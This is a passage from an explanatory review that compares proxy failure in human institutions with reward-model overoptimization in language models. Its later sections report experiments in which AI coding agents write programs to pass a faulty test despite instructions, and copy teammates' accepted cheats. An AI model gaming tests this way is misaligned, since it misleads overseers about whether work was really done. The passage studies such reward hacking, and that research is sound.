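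Wang, Zhang and colleagues can't yet predict when such a forecast will stop holding. The reversal seemed to depend on how far the language model had moved, and it moved furthest after a cut in the price of headers. They tested this in a new experiment with equal price rises and cuts. The models moved further after the cuts, but the predicted extra loss of quality did not appear.

Supply theory's predictions were also less accurate over longer periods. If training settles into the equilibrium the theory describes, quadrupling the KL penalty should reduce the eventual response to a price rise to a quarter. The response fell only by about half, from 7.4 extra formatting elements per answer to 3.9. After a price cut, the incentive could change during training, and at one penalty setting it reversed. The initial prices and covariances describe the pull on a language model at the start of training,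 so they become less reliable as training changes the model.

### When the checker responds to incentives too

Wang and colleagues fixed the rate of random checks themselves. In an organization, inspectors decide how hard to look, and they may look less when they expect to find nothing. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply a standard economic model of this, the inspection game, to a pair of language models. A solver can do honest work or cheat, and an auditor can check or not. At the point where neither gains by changing:

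share of honest work = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

share of work checked = solver's gain from cheating / extra penalty when caught

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each check and loses 1 for a false alarm. The solver then works honestly 45% of the time. If the solver gains 0.2 by cheating and loses 1 when caught, the auditor checks 20% of the work. Doubling the penalty halves the checking to 10% and leaves honesty at 45%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Harsher punishment first discourages cheating, but the auditor then has less reason to check, so cheating becomes attractive again.

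In the laboratory experiments on people that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher punishments reduced inspection, as predicted, but also deterred offenders more than the theory implies.

In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of a coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined, and the other, the auditor, wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. In one run with fixed rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time by the middle of training. They interpret this as the predicted effect, in which better work from the solver removes the auditor's reason to check.

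That interpretation doesn't fit their error rates well. On tasks outside the training set, 60% of the solver's answers were still wrong programs at the end, compared with 62% at the start, so the auditor had not run out of errors to find. The auditor lost nothing for ignoring a faulty program, but lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. Under those rewards, an auditor that was poor at writing tests might have stopped whatever the solver did. Agarwal and colleagues never varied the solver's penalty alone, so the paradox remains untested on language models.

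Their main result is that wrong programs fell to 29% of answers on those tasks when an algorithm kept switching between eight sets of rewards. The rate stayed near 60% for the three main alternatives, which all used fixed rewards. On a second benchmark, the rate was 57%, against 84% for the simplest fixed rewards. The improvement came partly from the solver declining more tasks, and it tended to decline those it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% over all tasks. A solver trained alone with a small fixed reward for declining cut wrong programs to 1%, but only by declining almost every task. These figures come from one training run per method. They show that changing the rewards can help, but they don't confirm the theory behind the method.

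### From reward models back to organizations

All these experiments apply ideas from the study of people to language models. Nobody appears to have published the reverse test, which would use a curve measured on reward models to predict what a school, an agency or a firm will do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that their analysis of Goodhart's law is relevant to public policy and education, but they support it with proofs and simulations.

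The covariance forecast would be easier to try than the curves because it doesn't need a common unit of pressure. Before JTPA moved its measurement date to three months after training, officials could have scored past trainees under both the old and new rules, then checked which agency practices were associated with higher scores under the new rule. That might have warned them about transport allowances. But this comparison would be less controlled than the language-model forecast, which compares answers to the same prompt from the same model, because agencies differ in many ways besides their practices.

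The closest work is on individuals. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied 1,557 people in Kenya who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. They paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls, to estimate how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls.

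Björkegren and colleagues then used those costs to design a rule for guessing traits such as income from phone use, and offered people money if the app guessed that they were high earners. When participants could see how the rule worked, the accuracy of standard machine-learning rules fell by an average of 23%, while that of the new rule fell by about 8%. The researchers measured people's responses to one set of rewards and used them to anticipate behavior under another, much as a developer would want to do with a reward model. But they studied people acting alone and didn't trace how a goal changes as pressure increases.

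Individual responses were also erratic. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that participants who saw the rule tended to change their habits in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often failed to change them in the right direction.

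## Does a general account of proxy failure cover both people and models?

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid residents for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Soon there were tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

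John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same mechanism explains Hanoi's rat bounty, teaching to the test, errors in machine learning, drug addiction and the coloring of some male fish. They call it proxy failure, meaning that a proxy drifts at least partly away from its goal. A mechanism this general should cover both schools and reward models.

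### Four roles and two conditions

In this account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the residents were the agents, and rat tails were the proxy.

None of these roles requires a mind. In addiction, the regulator is the brain's system for ranking actions, and the agents are neural representations that compete for its resources. The proxy is the dopamine signal, which normally helps the brain estimate how valuable an action is. A drug raises the signal directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking the drug. In the AI examples, the agents are the strategies or outcomes a system might choose.

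John and colleagues expect pressure toward proxy failure when agents gain or lose according to the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer many ways of raising the proxy without raising the goal, or the goal without raising the proxy. In a school, for example, teaching untested topics raises only learning, teaching tested topics raises both learning and scores, and coaching raises only scores. Rewarding scores draws effort toward coaching, perhaps at the expense of the untested topics.

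They also propose that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to also be the best way to reach the goal. One reason they give is that complex systems have more ways to fail, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the proposal. A test would need a measure of complexity that applies to both a school and a reward model, and they don't propose one.

The two conditions also do not predict how large a failure will be. Suppose that at one school, a unit of effort on either kind of real teaching adds one unit of learning, and a unit on tested topics or coaching adds one point to the score. In the linear model from the economics of incentives, the capture index is then 0.5. At a second school, where coaching adds only 0.1 points per unit of effort but everything else is the same, the index is 0.01. The two schools meet the same conditions and can choose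 the same activities. John and colleagues say that existing mathematical models belong to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like. They leave a full analysis of AI to others.

They do offer a reason to treat selection and incentives as one process. Natural selection, reinforcement and pay all amplify whatever has produced more of the proxy, whether or not anyone intends it. This works as a description, but it is less useful for forecasting because it ignores the difference between selecting from a fixed pool and rewarding people who can invent something new, such as a rat farm.

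### What can stop a proxy from failing

A proxy under pressure doesn't always fail. Some signals are hard to fake because the goal itself produces them. Others stay informative even when inflated, as grades do if they all rise by the same amount.

John and colleagues most emphasize pressure on the regulator. A company that pays for useless work loses money and may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to repair their measures. The managers watch the sales department, which in turn watches the staff who might cut calls short to make more of them. Soviet planners did not face this market pressure. In one story, probably apocryphal, a factory made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, then a single giant nail when they rewarded weight.

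The evidence from organizations supports this only loosely. The software company Larkin studied was a leader in a competitive industry and still lost a substantial share of its revenue to gaming. English hospitals faced no comparable market pressure, yet their waiting-time targets have one of the better records. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist who wrote one of the 20 commentaries on the article, doubts that failing systems disappear at all. He points out that churches have lasted for thousands of years, although observing their rites doesn't make people holy.

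### Objections to a single mechanism

Some commentators welcomed the unified account. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit extended it to animal welfare, where scientists had relied on stress markers because these were easy to measure objectively. They argue that this focus on stress is partly why the field overlooked whether animals had good experiences.

Others argued that proxies can also fail in ways the account doesn't cover. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues discuss scientific publishers, whose profit margins of 20% to 40% owe much to subsidies, monopoly rights and researchers' unpaid work. Profit was a poor measure of these firms' performance from the start, so a theory of how feedback makes proxies worse does little to explain its failure. The same may be true of the measures used in Job Corps, which had no correlation with the training centers' impacts.

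The philosopher Tuomas Pernu would narrow the definition further, arguing that proxy failure requires the controlled system to adapt in response to the controller and that anything else is only a misleading signal. By that standard, reinforcement learning can produce proxy failure but best-of-n can't, because it leaves the language model unchanged. Yet Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell with both methods, which suggests that adaptation isn't essential to the pattern.

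A more basic problem is that whether a proxy has failed depends on what an observer takes the goal to be. John and colleagues suggest that a peacock's tail can become a failed proxy if peahens keep choosing large tails that no longer indicate a healthy mate. The biologist Peter Nonacs agrees about how the birds behave but replies that, in evolutionary terms, a peahen's goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens. Sons with large tails attract more mates, so the tail remains an accurate proxy for that goal.

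A general account of proxy failure can fit almost any outcome if observers can choose the goal after seeing the results. New York's inflated exam scores also raise this problem, but researchers avoid it in reward-model experiments by fixing the gold reward before training begins.

### When maximizing a proxy must end badly

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth has since proposed a more exact condition that applies to any optimizer. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimizer with limited resources eventually drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Their guarantee of harm already requires enough room for an omitted attribute to fall. Neth objects that it also requires a scale of value with no worst possible level.

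His replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. If both are true, fully maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing.

In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources mean that

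2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The proxy is highest when happiness is 4.25 and beauty is zero. The next table adds the assumption that the optimizer does not change beauty until resources run out.

| Starting happiness and beauty | True value at start | Highest true value | True value at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6.00 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.25 |

Actual Balance holds in the first row but not in the second. True value rises and then falls in both, but in the second it ends slightly above where it started. A manager who asks whether a proxy will do harm may therefore get different answers depending on whether they compare the final value with the peak or with the starting point.

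The condition seems plausible for a school, where teaching nothing outside the test would probably be worse than the present curriculum. It also seems plausible for a language model whose answers have some good quality that the reward model can't detect. But Neth proves only what happens in the long run. He doesn't address how fast the decline comes or how strategic behavior affects it. In Chicago, scores rose even in the subjects without stakes, so a theorem about the long run gives little guidance on what the city should have expected after four years.

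### Do agents care about the goal?

People and language models differ in ways that could prevent one theory from covering both. Some differences may only change the value of a quantity already in the theory, while others may require a separate theory to explain how that quantity changes.

Many teachers want children to learn and many doctors want patients to recover, whatever the pay scheme. Bruce Burns, a psychologist, argues that such shared aims may matter more than the quality of the proxy. Hanoi's rat bounty might have worked reasonably well, he says, if residents had cared as much about getting rid of the rats as officials did. But a proxy can fail without a conflict of aims, because training can exploit a reward model without the language model wanting anything.

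The linear model can easily include fixed motivation. A teacher might put some effort into each kind of real teaching without any bonus, with the bonus adding effort according to the score. The same equation describes a language model that is penalized for moving away from its starting behavior, with that behavior in place of the teacher's motives. In the school example with an index of 0.5, a devoted teacher produces more learning, but half of any gain caused by the bonus is still false.

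The bonus could also weaken the motive. John and colleagues cite work suggesting that teachers and doctors under close supervision lose the time and the will to do things that are hard to measure. Suppose each unit of bonus removes k units of the effort the teacher would have made anyway on each kind of real teaching. The index becomes

1 − (1 − 2k) / (2 − k)

This is 0.5 when k = 0. It rises to 1 at k = 0.5, where the bonus produces no extra learning, and to 1.5 at k = 0.8, where learning falls. The formula can include k, but predicting k requires a theory of how rewards affect people's motives. Studying reward models can't supply that theory, because the usual KL penalty is measured from a starting model that stays fixed throughout training.

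John and colleagues don't estimate the size of this effect. In the Indian trial, students also improved in subjects that earned no bonus, so k was probably small there. New York's exam marks showed that caring about students doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

Like people, language models sometimes pass up an easy gain on the proxy. John and colleagues describe encouraging intrinsic motivation as a remedy unique to humans, but some of the language models that Ozer and Nti tested never cheated. A forecast for those models would have to include whatever kept them from cheating.

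### Does the overseer revise the measure?

Regulators often respond to gaming by changing the measure, and agents then find ways around the new one. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill and give an example from pregnancy. Mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of it, and mothers came to require more, until embryos were producing enormous amounts. Universities similarly add new publication metrics when researchers learn to manipulate the old ones.

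Browning and Veit doubt that the cycle has to continue forever. They expect that a few measures of different aspects of welfare could settle into a stable set. John and colleagues themselves point out that drugs became much safer over the twentieth century, although companies repeatedly found ways around the regulations.

The biologist Keith Harris argues that the outcome depends on relative speeds. Costly signals can stay reliable if receivers quickly stop responding to inflated ones, and if the cost of producing the signal falls slowly. A simple calculation applies the same idea to an organization. Suppose gaming adds g points a year to the gap between proxy and goal, and a revision every T years removes a share s of the gap. Just before each revision, the gap settles at

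gT / s

If gaming adds 10 points a year and each revision removes half the gap, the gap settles at 20 points with yearly revisions and 40 with one every two years. Retraining a reward model in rounds is the same kind of process. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimization shrank but never disappeared, which loosely fits this pattern. So far, including revision in the general account has only added parameters to it.

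The calculation fails when agents foresee the revision. Managers at the Polish bank eased off in good months because high sales would raise their next target, so predicting their behavior requires a model of a repeated game in which each side anticipates the other. A language model in ordinary RLHF, however, gets no reward in the current round for making the next reward model give it higher scores.

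Neth discusses a less ambitious form of revision, in which the overseer stops optimizing as soon as things get worse and then looks for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling. Developers with a gold reward can check this during training, but Kentucky waited two years for its first comparison with NAEP. Neth adds that a government might have legal or institutional reasons to keep a failing measure.

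### Do abler agents game more?

Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, argues that agents usually have the advantage because employers hire experts for skills they lack. His example is a salesperson who exploits an accelerating commission by closing a year's deals in one quarter. The employer can fix that plan, but an expert salesperson will probably find another weakness.

The evidence on whether greater ability leads to more gaming is mixed. At the Polish bank, employees who understood the plan better gamed it more, but those with a master's degree did not. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger language model exploited its proxy no faster than a smaller one.

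These results are compatible if there is more than one kind of ability. In the linear model, an agent who finds every kind of work easier raises the goal and the proxy in the same proportion, so the index doesn't change. If the agent is better only at coaching, the index changes. In the earlier example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when coaching becomes twice as productive. Ability is then a parameter, as long as researchers measure the relevant skill, and years of education or model size may be poor substitutes for that measurement.

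*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides newer evidence from AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He instructed them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. He varied how many cheating programs the agents could see in a record of their teammates' work, each labeled as accepted.

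| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

In a related experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It could evidently find the fault, so inability probably doesn't explain its honesty. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the difference between models. How the models rank may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

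The models differ in training as well as ability, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of ability. They do show that stronger models don't always cheat more. An agent that becomes able enough to discover a method nobody had listed is harder for any theory to handle, because a parameter can't describe an action that the theory's model leaves out.

### Does gaming spread between agents?

All the theories so far treat each agent separately, but people and AI agents can learn tricks from one another. In Vaid's first experiments, 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

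The record might spread cheating by showing agents how to do it or by suggesting that it is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so apparent permission matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

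Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Those two rates give a rough idea of how much the spread could matter. Suppose every agent has six randomly chosen neighbors, and x is the share who cheated in the last round. The share in the next round is

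0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − x)⁶)

The share of agents who cheat settles at about 42%. It would settle at 3% if a cheating neighbor raised an agent's chance of cheating to only 8%. The reward for passing the tests is the same in both cases, so a curve that relates gaming to pressure alone could not predict the difference. Predicting it requires a theory of contagion and information about who sees whose work.

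We can't assume the 42% figure applies to other groups. Agents with cheating neighbors may have differed from the rest in other ways, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. There is stronger evidence for the effect of seeing a cheat, because in the experiments on labels Vaid controlled what agents saw.

For people, Vaid cites earlier research on littering and public disorder, in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had. That suggests a similar tendency, but littering is very different from changing a student's answers. A more relevant experiment would tell a random subset of employees about a colleague's successful gaming, then audit the work of all the employees.

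When a model is trained against a reward model, all its answers come from one set of weights, so an update that rewards a trick in one answer can make the trick more likely in many others. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning therefore include the effect of this sharing. In a school district, a trick that one teacher discovers may never reach the others, so a curve for schools would depend partly on how much teachers talk to one another.

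The response to gaming also affects how common it becomes. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate warned the others that a test was faulty and that the rules forbade working around it. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did when the record showed it had already been accepted.
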